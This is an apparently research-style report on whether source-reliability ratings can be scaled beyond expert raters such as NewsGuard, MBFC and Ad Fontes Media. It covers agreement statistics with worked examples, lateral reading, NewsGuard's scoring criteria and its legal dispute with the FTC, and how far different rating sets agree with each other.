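# Can judgments of source reliability be scaled without expert gatekeepers?

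## What a judgment of source reliability is, and how agreement is measured

Source reliability is how far a reader can trust a publisher or website to be accurate. Librarians judge it when they decide what to buy, fact-checkers judge it when they decide which sources to rely on, and rating services such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) publish or sell scores for whole websites. These professionals never assess most sources. It is an open question whether crowds of ordinary readers, signals computed from the web, or language models could provide the same judgments for the rest.

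Many sources remain unrated. Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) counted 305 million responding domains (registered site names, such as reuters.com). NewsGuard says in *News Reliability Ratings* that it covers more than 35,000 sources. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) merged six sets of expert ratings into one of the biggest sets open to researchers, with 11,520 domains.

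Most of those 305 million domains are shops, parked names and company brochures, so the raw ratio exaggerates the gap. The links people share give a fairer picture. In *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2022) collected 41 million links from posts about health and found that they led to 554,378 different domains. Only 2.6% of the domains had a credibility rating, but they accounted for 47% of the links. Professionals have rated the sites with the most traffic and left a great many smaller ones unrated.

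Search engines, social platforms and AI systems have to rank sources in the long tail anyway. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of recommendation on X, points out that no verdict on a post's claim exists when the platform first recommends it. The source is often the only evidence available, yet source labels covered only about 2.2% of the records in that study. New sites are harder still to judge because they have no reputation to look up. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, argue that cheap machine-written text has made it infeasible to rate such sites manually.

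### Source, article and claim

Researchers in this field often write "credibility" where others write "reliability", and they have no agreed definition of it. According to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024), they do agree that a judgment of credibility always has a target, either a piece of content or its source. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) distinguishes three levels of target: the claim, the article and the publisher. Labels for single claims are the most precise and the most expensive. Because there are far fewer publishers than claims, labeling publishers is cheap, and dataset builders commonly apply a publisher's label to everything it publishes.

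That step can go wrong in both directions. On 15 November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press (AP), which Lin and colleagues give as an example of a high-quality source, reported in a bulletin that Russian missiles were responsible. *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022) says the bulletin relied on one unnamed US intelligence official, although AP normally requires a second source. The same day, the Russian state news agency TASS carried a defence ministry statement that the wreckage had nothing to do with Russian fire. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Daily Source Bias Check* (2020) had already rated TASS "Questionable" for propaganda, conspiracy theories and poor sourcing. Polish investigators later concluded that the missile belonged to Ukraine and was of Soviet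 or Russian make, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland officially confirms that Ukrainian missile fell in Przewodów in 2022* (2023).

So the good source got the central fact wrong and the poor source got it right. That does not make the TASS dispatch a good article, because it also carried the ministry's accusation of a deliberate provocation by Polish media and officials, a separate claim that the Polish finding does not support.

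Neither rating was mistaken, though, because a domain-level rating, one score for a whole website, only estimates how likely an article is to be reliable before anyone has read it. AP issued a formal correction the next day and dismissed the reporter, which is roughly the behaviour a high rating is supposed to predict.

How often a source's reliability differs from that of its individual articles depends heavily on the material. *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) matches medical articles to claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Among the pairings that involved a reliable source, automatic labels marked 17% as false and 20% as true, and left most of the others undecided. Fact-checkers pick claims that somebody already doubts, so the sample over-represents doubtful claims. Unreliable sources also commonly publish reliable text. Low-quality sites often reprint AP copy,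 as Lin and colleagues note, so the same text appears under two very different source scores.

A source's reliability also varies with the subject. Wikipedia's volunteer-edited list *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* says that an otherwise strong source may be unreliable on highly technical matters outside its usual field, and that even social media posts can serve as sources for routine facts about their authors. A single score for each website averages over these differences.

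### Leaning, popularity and transparency

Political leaning is a different property from reliability, although raters often mix the two. The New York Times scores 0.86 on the 0-to-1 scale constructed by Lin and colleagues, who note that its content can lean left while its facts are correct. Eldifrawi and colleagues instead treat political bias in either direction as a sign of lower credibility. Raters who follow these two approaches will score a partisan but careful magazine differently, even if neither makes an error.

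Popularity is also a poor stand-in for reliability. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) observe that social media platforms often amplify low-quality content because like-minded audiences engage with it. Widely viewed misleading content can also come from respected newsrooms. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) summarises a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook in early 2021. The most-viewed link was a story from a well-regarded outlet about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline strongly suggested that the vaccine was the cause, although the article said the cause of death was uncertain. The story drew 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for everything that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation.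 Domains with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of all views in the data, and a filter based on source credibility would have missed this story because its outlet was well regarded.

Transparency, meaning openness about who owns a site and who writes for it, is the hardest to separate from reliability because some scores include it by design. NewsGuard rates sites on nine criteria, which *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists in full. Some concern accuracy, such as not repeatedly publishing false content, and others concern disclosure, such as naming the owners and labelling advertisements. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a dataset of news articles, records that NewsGuard then gave 22 of its 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 7.5 for labelling advertising. A site that repeatedly published false content but met the other eight criteria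 would have scored 78, above the 60 points NewsGuard required for a "reliable" verdict. Probably few sites fail only that criterion, but the example shows that the score measures more than accuracy.

### Two meanings of "without gatekeepers"

In this report, an expert gatekeeper is a trained person whose judgment decides how a source is classed. The term has also been used in health information, where Gunther Eysenbach's *Medicine 2.0* (2008) describes gatekeepers as intermediaries between the reader and the information, so the result depends heavily on how good the intermediary is. Readers can bypass them and search alone, or take guidance from networks of other users, which Eysenbach calls "apomediation".

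Doing without gatekeepers can have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, no expert rates each source, but experts may still have supplied the examples a method learned from and the answers researchers score it against. In the strong sense, no expert judgment is used at all, even in the training labels or the benchmark.

Eldifrawi and colleagues' system is a clear case of the weak sense. It rates a site from its articles, without being given the site's name. A language model classes each article for factual accuracy, propaganda, bias and deceptive headlines. Recent articles get more weight, so one from the newest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and so on. A decision tree, which is a learned sequence of yes-or-no tests, then turns the weighted totals into a rating for the site. No expert looks at the new site, but the tree learned from MBFC's labels, and the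 researchers tested it on other sites that MBFC had labelled. They recognised this dependence, and chose not to let the system learn its own time weights partly because it might pick up MBFC's particular habits.

The same holds at far larger scale. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) mapped the links among 45 to 51 million domains in each monthly snapshot of the web. They then used the 11,520 scores from Lin and colleagues to train and test models that predict a site's credibility score from links and text. They also gathered 662,575 yes-or-no labels from other sources, but the great majority come from phishing-detection lists, which show whether a site is fraudulent, not whether its reporting is accurate.

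Scaling in the weak sense, by extending eleven thousand expert scores to fifty million sites, would still be a considerable achievement. But it would reproduce the experts' blind spots along with their knowledge, and it could not show that the experts were dispensable. The strong sense needs another standard, such as events whose facts come out later. Przewodów is one such event, though its facts took ten months and a prosecutor's investigation to establish.

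### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same answer. van der Sluis (2024), in *How Everyone Can Agree on What Counts as Quality Information*, reports 6 to 32% agreement for people assessing the quality of information. In one of his own experiments, agreement rose from 18% to 61% once participants had context, such as the assessor's expertise and the reputation of the source. Percentages are misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If nearly every site on a list is sound, two raters can agree nearly always by calling sites reliable without checking them. Researchers therefore use other measures. In an invented example that shows how these behave, two raters score six sources from 0 to 100, and each calls a source reliable if it gets 60 or more.

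| Source | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 1's verdict | Rater 2's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 92 | reliable | reliable |
| B | 72 | 58 | reliable | unreliable |
| C | 70 | 42 | reliable | unreliable |
| D | 68 | 41 | reliable | unreliable |
| E | 50 | 40 | unreliable | unreliable |
| F | 6 | 4 | unreliable | unreliable |

**Correlation of scores (r).** For each source, take the distance of each rater's score from that rater's own average, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Dividing by the spread of the scores puts the result between -1 and 1:

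r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here r is 0.93. The calculation subtracts each rater's own average, so a rater's general harshness does not affect r. If Rater 2 took another 20 points off every score, r would still be 0.93.

**Rank correlation (ρ)** is the same calculation applied to ranks. Both raters put the sources in the order A to F, so ρ is exactly 1.

**Kappa (κ).** Kappa measures how often raters agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The raters agree on A, E and F, which is 3 out of 6, or 0.50. Rater 1 says "reliable" four times in six and Rater 2 once in six, so random verdicts in those proportions would agree with probability (4/6 × 1/6) + (2/6 × 5/6) = 0.39. Kappa is therefore (0.50 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.18, barely better than chance.

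If we take Rater 1's verdicts as correct, **AUC** is the share of pairs of one reliable and one unreliable source in which Rater 2 scores the reliable source higher. The four reliable and two unreliable sources form eight pairs. Rater 2 scores the reliable source higher in all eight, so AUC is 1, whereas guessing would give about 0.5.

The two raters agree perfectly by two measures and almost not at all by a third, because they rank the sources identically but the cut-off still splits them on half the sources. The same thing happens with real ratings. In the data of Lin and colleagues, the Chicago Tribune gets 0.90 from the rating company Ad Fontes Media and 0.58 from a group of professional fact-checkers, so with a cut-off of 0.60 it would pass on the first scale and fail on the second. A platform that ranks search results may need only the order, but for one that blocks or labels sites,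 agreement at the cut-off matters more than the correlation.

Some researchers add a middle class around the cutoff. In *Flow of online misinformation during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a study of Italian posts, three annotators sorted domains with a middle class for scores between 55 and 65. They reached a κ of 0.63, which the study calls moderate. A middle class like this would help with source B in the table, but not with C and D, where the raters are 27 or 28 points apart.

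The choice of sources matters as much as the choice of measure. Without A and F, the two easy cases, r falls from 0.93 to 0.54. Rank correlation has the same problem. If Rater 2 had put the middle four in exactly the opposite order to Rater 1, ρ would be -1 for those four but +0.43 for all six, only because both raters can tell an excellent source from a dreadful one. A study that samples famous newspapers and notorious hoax sites will report high agreement almost regardless of how its raters judge the sources in between. The 300 sites in the test by Eldifrawi and colleagues were split equally among low, medium and high credibility, which is a better design than extremes alone but still not the mix that a search engine handles.

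### Agreement is not accuracy

All these measures compare one set of judgments with another, and nearly all the research on source reliability measures only this agreement. When Eldifrawi and colleagues report 95% accuracy in classifying the factuality of sites, they mean that the system gave the same label as MBFC 95% of the time. If MBFC has mislabeled a site, a system's correct label for that site counts as an error.

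Lin and colleagues still take agreement as a sign that the differences between sites are real, because their six sets of experts ranked sites similarly despite using different criteria. This is reasonable, but they concede that averaging cannot remove a bias shared by every rater. The sets are also not all independent. Iffy+, a widely used list of low-credibility sites, includes two of MBFC's categories, so agreement between Iffy+ and MBFC partly reflects the same ratings being counted twice.

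Few studies check ratings of source reliability against the content itself. Broniatowski and colleagues did so by reading 3,000 posts and coding them for false claims about COVID-19. Among posts linking to "more credible" sources, 5.33% contained such claims, and some of those were only reporting or debunking them. The rate for "not credible" sources was 3.67 times as high, or roughly one post in five. The ratings therefore carried information about truth, although most posts linking to even the lowest-rated sources contained no explicit falsehood. The rates for "less credible" sources (8.50%) and unrated sources (7.33%) did not differ significantly from the rate for "more credible" ones.

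## How librarians, fact-checkers and rating services assess sources

Librarians judged sources long before the web existed, largely by judging the publisher. A library's selection policy typically lists criteria such as the standing of the author and publisher, the work's accuracy, age and price, and whether the library's readers need it. Librarians can't read everything on offer, so they rely on reviews in trade journals. Many academic libraries also run "approval plans", under which a supplier sends them whatever certain publishers bring out in certain subjects. The library then judges a book by its publisher instead of reading it, much as someone using a domain-level rating judges an article by its website.

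Most websites had no trade reviews and no familiar publisher, so librarians taught students to check pages themselves. The best-known checklist is the CRAAP test, which Sarah Blakeslee, a librarian at California State University, Chico, published in 2004. It has five headings:

- currency: when did somebody write or last update the page?
- relevance: does it answer the question at hand?
- authority: who wrote it, and with what qualifications?
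- accuracy: does evidence support it, and do other sources confirm it?
- purpose: does it exist to inform, to sell or to persuade?

A student can answer most checklist questions from the site itself, where the owner controls the answers. A lobby group can post a recent date, an author with a doctorate, footnotes and a mission statement about research, and all of it can be true. In *Educating for Misunderstanding*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2020) asked 263 students at an American state university to judge two web pages and let them use the whole internet to do it. More than two-thirds did not notice that a "news story" came from a satirical site. About 95% did not find the public relations firm behind a site that described its research as nonpartisan. The researchers put much of the blame on the checklist advice that universities give students.

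### Leaving the site

For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they judged live websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two professional-looking sites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred members that broke away in 2002 after the Academy endorsed adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while many historians thought the two about equal and most students preferred the College.

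Another task used minimumwage.com, a site of the Employment Policies Institute. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that has worked for the restaurant industry, runs the institute from its own offices. The fact-checkers traced the connection, but several historians and most students never did.

The groups differed mainly in the order in which they worked. Historians and students tended to read down the page, weighing its logo, references and prose. Fact-checkers left the page almost at once and searched for the organisation behind the site in new browser tabs, looking over a whole page of results before clicking on any. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. It was faster and gave better answers. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had picked sites whose appearance hid their backers, where close reading does worst. The gap would probably have been narrower on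 ordinary newspapers.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, turned the habit into a routine called SIFT in 2019: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotations and images back to their original context. Schools can teach this kind of checking. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, reports a trial in one urban school district, where high-school teachers gave six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading. The 271 students who took them improved more at judging online material than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so keener teachers might account for part of the difference.

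In lateral reading, readers look up what other people have said about a site, so they rely largely on others' judgments. A new site may have no such judgments, or only ones its owner has planted. Each reader also has to repeat the same few minutes of work for every unfamiliar site. Rating services do that work once and let everyone else use the result.

### How the services produce a score

NewsGuard employs journalists to assess websites. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* (current version April 2026), an analyst first examines the site and looks into its ownership and finances. The analyst then drafts a "Nutrition Label", a written explanation with a verdict on each of nine criteria. If the site looks likely to fail any criterion, the analyst contacts its owner before publication, and the label includes any relevant reply. At least one senior editor and NewsGuard's co-chief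 executives review every label. An owner who still disagrees can send a longer complaint, which NewsGuard publishes and links from the label.

NewsGuard awards either all or none of the points for each criterion. It concedes that this may make the scores less precise, but says partial credit is not feasible when people are rating thousands of sites. If a criterion does not apply to a site, the site gets the points anyway.

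Two hypothetical sites illustrate the effect of the weights. Site X is a specialist newsletter whose pseudonymous author reports accurately from original documents. It carries no advertising, mixes reporting with opinion, and has published no correction in the past year. Site Y is a health news site with a named owner, a staff page and a corrections column, but it keeps publishing false claims about vaccines.

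| Criterion | Points | Site X | Site Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
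| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 (does not apply) | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **57.5** | **60** |

Y scores higher than X. NewsGuard labels sites scoring 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions" and those scoring 40 to 59 "Proceed with Caution", which counts as unreliable. Y loses 40 points for a single fault, because the criteria list publishing false content as a reason to fail both the first criterion and the second. A real site like Y would probably also leave some of its false claims uncorrected, and so lose another 12.5 points and fall to 47.5. X would then rank above Y, as it should, but it would still be rated unreliable without having published anything false.

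X's failure on NewsGuard's corrections criterion is odd. NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year, presumably because every newsroom makes mistakes. That is a fair test of a daily newspaper, but a careful one-person newsletter may have had nothing to correct.

X could also raise its score without changing its reporting. If the author gave a real name and a short biography, and stated who owns and edits the site, X would gain 17.5 points and reach 75, which is "Generally Credible". NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Those changes are good for readers, but some scores have risen for reasons that may have little to do with accuracy. NewsGuard acknowledges a related weakness in its scoring. An excellent outlet that hides its reporters' names because they are in danger gets 95 instead of 100.

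Much of the scoring still depends on judgment. An analyst must decide when misleading content becomes "egregiously" misleading, and when there is enough of it to risk misleading a visitor on an important topic. Under a special rule, state-owned media can fail the first criterion for quoting their government's false claims accurately but uncritically.

NewsGuard used to show a green mark for scores of 60 and above and a red one for lower scores. In 2019, Fox News, which failed three of the nine criteria, and The New York Times, which passed all nine, both had green marks (News Literacy Matters, 2019). NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that readers would see the exact score instead. NewsGuard's wording still follows the old cut-off, so a score of 59 means "unreliable" and a score of 60 does not.

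Media Bias/Fact Check is a much smaller operation, which Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015 and still runs with a few helpers. It rates each outlet separately for political bias and for factual reporting, with six grades for factual reporting from "very high" to "very low". To choose a grade, a reviewer considers how often fact-checkers have found the outlet's claims false, how well it sources its stories, how open it is about its ownership, and how one-sided it is. Failed fact checks count for a lot, so the rating relies partly on other people's work, and an obscure site that no fact-checker has examined starts with no failed checks against it. Outlets that object can write in to request another review.

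Ad Fontes Media, which the patent lawyer Vanessa Otero built around a widely shared chart of news outlets, rates outlets by scoring individual articles. A panel of at least three analysts, including one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centrist, reads each article and scores it for reliability from 0 to 64 and for bias from -42 to +42. The company averages the panel's scores, then combines the scores for a sample of articles into a score for the outlet, giving unreliable articles more weight. Of the three services, it comes closest to measuring what an outlet publishes, but it also requires the most labour because at least three people must read each article.

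### Coverage and cost

By February 2026 NewsGuard had rated 38,742 sources, but only 12,765 of them were websites, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The rest include television programmes and podcasts. The website count is slightly more than the 11,520 domains in the merged set of Lin and colleagues. NewsGuard began in 2018, so it has added an average of about six websites per working day. At that pace, rating the 554,378 domains that Broniatowski and colleagues found in posts about health would take more than three centuries, even if no rating were ever updated.

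Keeping ratings up to date is also a large job. In 2019, when NewsGuard rated far fewer sites, News Literacy Matters reported that it updated ratings every three months or sooner. Doing that for 12,765 websites would take about 200 reviews every working day. NewsGuard now says only that it updates ratings "periodically".

The only NewsGuard staffing figure in circulation is old. InfluenceWatch, which profiles organisations from a conservative standpoint, reported that NewsGuard had more than 30 staff contributing to reviews when it had rated more than 6,000 websites, or roughly 200 sites per person. More analysts would help, but the co-chief executives must review every label, which would still limit output.

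NewsGuard responds that attention is concentrated, and says its ratings cover sources that account for more than 95% of engagement. In the health posts that Broniatowski and colleagues collected, only 47% of links went to rated domains. Both figures could be right, because the first measures engagement and the second counts links of every kind in posts on a single subject.

MBFC ratings are free to read. NewsGuard charges individuals a monthly subscription and licenses its database to companies at undisclosed prices.

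### Who pays, and who objects

Those corporate customers include advertisers and, more recently, AI companies. Advertisers need the ratings because software now places most online advertisements, and an average campaign appears on about 44,000 websites, which is more than any advertiser can check and more than three times as many as NewsGuard has rated. According to NewsGuard, the American insurer Geico was the largest advertiser on the Kremlin-controlled Sputnik News in 2019 without knowing it. Advertising agencies therefore buy lists of sites to use or avoid.

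A low rating can thus cost a publisher money, and publishers on both the left and the right have fought back. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with low ratings, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in 2025, holding that the ratings were protected opinion. Newsmax, a conservative television network and website, complained to politicians instead. NewsGuard denies favouring either side and points out that it scores Fox News above the liberal channel MSNBC. Uneven scores need not come from hostility. A researcher quoted by the Complexity Science Hub says that small, highly partisan sites often lack the editorial practices and disclosures for which NewsGuard gives points.

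The most serious challenge has come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. On 20 May 2025, after Ferguson had become chairman, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, an order for documents similar to a subpoena. The FTC used its 31 parts to request material going back to NewsGuard's founding, including material on every rating, the methods behind the ratings, the company's finances and the names of its customers.

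A second measure came from the conditions the FTC set for approving the advertising group Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of its rival Interpublic. The first draft, in June 2025, barred the merged company from arrangements that steered advertising according to a publisher's political or ideological viewpoint. Newsmax complained that this would not cover NewsGuard, which says it does not rate viewpoints. In September the FTC widened the definition of viewpoint to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". The FTC (2025) stresses that Omnicom may still withhold advertising on these grounds when an individual client expressly tells it to.

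NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. It argues that rating news outlets is journalism, which the First Amendment protects from government interference, and that the FTC was using competition law as a pretext to punish it for its opinions. As evidence of motive, it cites Ferguson's remark to an interviewer that regulators can investigate companies and "cost you a lot of money", so it is easiest to do what they say. It also says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep advertisements off unsuitable sites, too little to affect competition. Its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from that business, and one long-standing client had declined to renew, citing the need for "a more cautious approach".

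The FTC replies that a single advertiser may avoid any site it likes, but competing agencies that collude to avoid the same sites can deprive a publisher of revenue. A shared list of "unsafe" sites, on this argument, makes such collusion easy. Ferguson wrote for the Commission in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (March 2026) that NewsGuard was one of seventeen recipients of demands still outstanding in the same inquiry. Others included advertising agencies and trade associations, which had not published ratings like NewsGuard's, so he saw no reason to think that the ratings had prompted the demand. Staff had narrowed the demand in January. He noted that NewsGuard did not claim to have changed anything it published in the nine months since receiving it. He also argued that the merger condition covers every organisation offering such ratings without naming any, and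 that the condition could not explain a demand issued before it.

Both sides have a point, partly because they are arguing about different things. However accurate or biased the ratings were, agencies could break competition law by conspiring to boycott a publisher, and a government could violate the First Amendment by punishing a rater for its opinions. The merger condition is the weakest part of the FTC's position because it goes beyond agreements between competitors and also stops Omnicom from deciding on its own to buy a service's reliability ratings and apply them for all its clients. It also treats any judgment about accuracy or journalistic standards as a political viewpoint, which leaves no room for rating reliability separately from political leaning.

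The FTC dropped its demand for documents in April 2026, after three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis (an early investor in NewsGuard), accepted conditions like Omnicom's. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC told the court that these settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made matters worse because they barred more agencies from using its ratings unless a client asked. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC during the case. An attorney for NewsGuard said the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later remedy. NewsGuard remained free to ask again, and it appealed immediately.

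Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog that received a similar demand on the same day, fared better than NewsGuard. A different judge blocked that demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation. In May 2026, LexBlog reports, the FTC settled the case by withdrawing the demand and promising not to issue a comparable one. Media Matters could point to particular articles that had angered officials, whereas the FTC's March order emphasizes that NewsGuard names no single rating or report that set off the investigation.

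The appeals court in Washington heard NewsGuard's case on 6 October 2026. The judges pressed its lawyer on what harm the investigation and the merger condition had done, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. News coverage up to early December shows no ruling. The conditions still bind Omnicom, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis.

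## How well professional ratings agree with each other

NewsGuard's critics would have a weaker case if other professionals independently gave the same sites similar scores. Lin and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, comparing six sets of ratings as they stood in 2022.

| Rating set | Sites rated | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | staff journalists using nine criteria |
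| Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 | researchers who merged existing lists of problematic sites |
| MBFC | 3,216 | Dave Van Zandt and helpers |
| Iffy | 1,388 | taken from MBFC's low-credibility ratings |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | panels of at least three analysts |
| Fact-checkers | 60 | eight professionals, asked how much they trusted each site |

Lin and colleagues put every set of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the sets in pairs. The correlations (r) ran from 0.32 to 0.86, and the rank correlations (ρ) from 0.32 to 0.90. The low end is probably partly due to Iffy, which lists only unreliable sites. Lin and colleagues scored every listed site 0 and every other site 1, even if nobody had judged it reliable. What Does It Mean, a conspiracy site, got 0.00 from the fact-checkers and 0.11 from MBFC, but 1.00 for Iffy because it was not on the list.

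The overlaps were small. NewsGuard and MBFC had 1,691 sites in common, about a fifth of NewsGuard's list and half of MBFC's. NewsGuard and the fact-checkers had only 44. Sites that several raters assess also tend to be famous or notorious. The fact-checkers' 60 sites consisted of 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 producers of fake news, a mixture that tends to inflate correlations. Agreement could well be lower on obscure sites, where an automated method would be used most.

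Some of the individual scores differ widely:

| Site | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Lasser and colleagues | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| The New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
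| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four raters put the two big newspapers at the top, but MBFC and the fact-checkers disagree about Common Dreams, a progressive news and opinion site. MBFC gives it 0.75, well above Fox News, while the fact-checkers give it 0.03, below Breitbart. Part of the gap may be because the fact-checkers rated how much they trusted a site, whereas MBFC grades a site's factual record and political bias.

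These ratings are also getting old. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) has now reviewed 10,808 sources, according to its *About This Data*, and rewrote its scoring rules in 2025, so a new comparison could give different results.

### Merging the ratings into one score

Lin and colleagues also wanted a single score for each of their 11,520 sites, but most sites had few ratings. The five sets other than Iffy contained 16,504 of a possible 57,600 ratings, or about 1.4 per site. The researchers filled the gaps by imputation, or predicting each missing rating from the ratings a site does have. If Ad Fontes usually gives about 0.8 to sites that MBFC scores 0.9, for example, the program can predict roughly 0.8 for a site that only MBFC has rated. The program works through the sets repeatedly, using its earlier predictions to improve later ones. The fact-checkers' set ended up with 60 real scores and more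 than 11,000 predicted ones.

Next came principal component analysis, a method for condensing many columns of numbers into a few. It looks for the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the sites out as much as possible. That sum, the first component, became the site's overall score, and it captured 68% of the variation in the data. If *n* columns vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r̄, the share that the first component captures is

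share = [1 + (n − 1) × r̄] / n

Lin and colleagues used 16 columns of ratings because three of the six sets rate more than one quality. If the columns were unrelated, the first principal component would explain 1/16 of the variance, or 6%. A share of 68% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.66 between columns.

That figure overstates how far independent experts agree. Eight of the 16 columns come from just two raters, MBFC and Ad Fontes, and at least six are averages or minimums of other ratings, so they correlate with those ratings automatically. The researchers also produced several versions of the data with missing ratings filled in, and kept the one in which the raters correlated most strongly. Their simulations showed that the method recovers missing ratings fairly well, which supports using the scores, but the correlations between real ratings remain the best evidence of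 agreement.

The composite also includes ratings of political neutrality, so an accurate but partisan site loses marks. The public version omits NewsGuard's scores for licensing reasons. At least 1,800 of the sites had ratings only from NewsGuard, so their published scores rest almost entirely on predictions of what other raters would have given them. Researchers still use the composite to measure reliability. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), for instance, uses it to grade news outlets, with ABC News at 0.86 and Newsmax at 0.29.

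Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* extend the idea to 24,118 domains. The fact-checking organisation collected dozens of lists from academics, journalists and volunteers, converted each to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the results for each site. A list qualified if it met three of five conditions, such as a transparent method or recognised experts as authors. Some conversions needed a lot of judgment. The French weekly Courrier International describes its sources in prose, which an analyst turned into numbers. The German tabloid Bild got 0.5 because the weekly's description was more favourable about its circulation than its quality.

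Science Feedback gives no figure for how far its raters agree, and "consensus" overstates the agreement behind some of the scores. It automatically gave a 1 to 6,246 domains from a ranking of research centres, about a quarter of the total, without anyone assessing what they publish. Its lists include the composite by Lin and colleagues as well as MBFC and Ad Fontes, which were already part of that composite, so their ratings count twice. Some of the input is public opinion rather than expert judgment. A news outlet gets a 1 if at least half of the people in a public survey trust it and fewer than a quarter distrust it.

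### Where to draw the line

Many researchers count a site as untrustworthy if NewsGuard gives it less than 60 points out of 100. Lin and colleagues found that the equivalent cut-off of 0.60 would fail 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated, but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated. Much of the difference comes from the choice of sites, because 40 of the 60 on the fact-checkers' list were hyperpartisan or fake. But the fact-checkers were also strict. Since 80% of their list is 48 sites, about eight mainstream outlets must also have scored below the cut-off.

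Even with a single rater, a cut-off can make results unstable. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (2025), Lühring, Metzler and colleagues found that NewsGuard's ratings had been fairly stable since 2022, but they warned against reducing them to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". According to a summary on communication researcher Fabio Giglietto's website, the team used different versions of NewsGuard's database to repeat an earlier analysis of links that politicians had posted on Twitter. With the 2024 version, the share of untrustworthy links posted by politicians from the German party AfD roughly doubled, almost entirely because Bild had fallen below the 60-point cut-off. When the team used the full scores instead, the results barely changed between versions.

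### Agreement on individual criteria

Two services can give a site the same verdict for different reasons. Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, compared NewsGuard's results for 31 Italian outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that scores news sites for their risk of carrying disinformation. They had both sets of results because they held a NewsGuard licence and had carried out GDI's assessment of Italian media themselves.

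NewsGuard and GDI agreed on 24 of the 31 outlets (77%), passing 20 and failing four. NewsGuard passed the other seven and GDI failed them. Because NewsGuard passed 27 of the 31, much of the agreement would have occurred by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.42.

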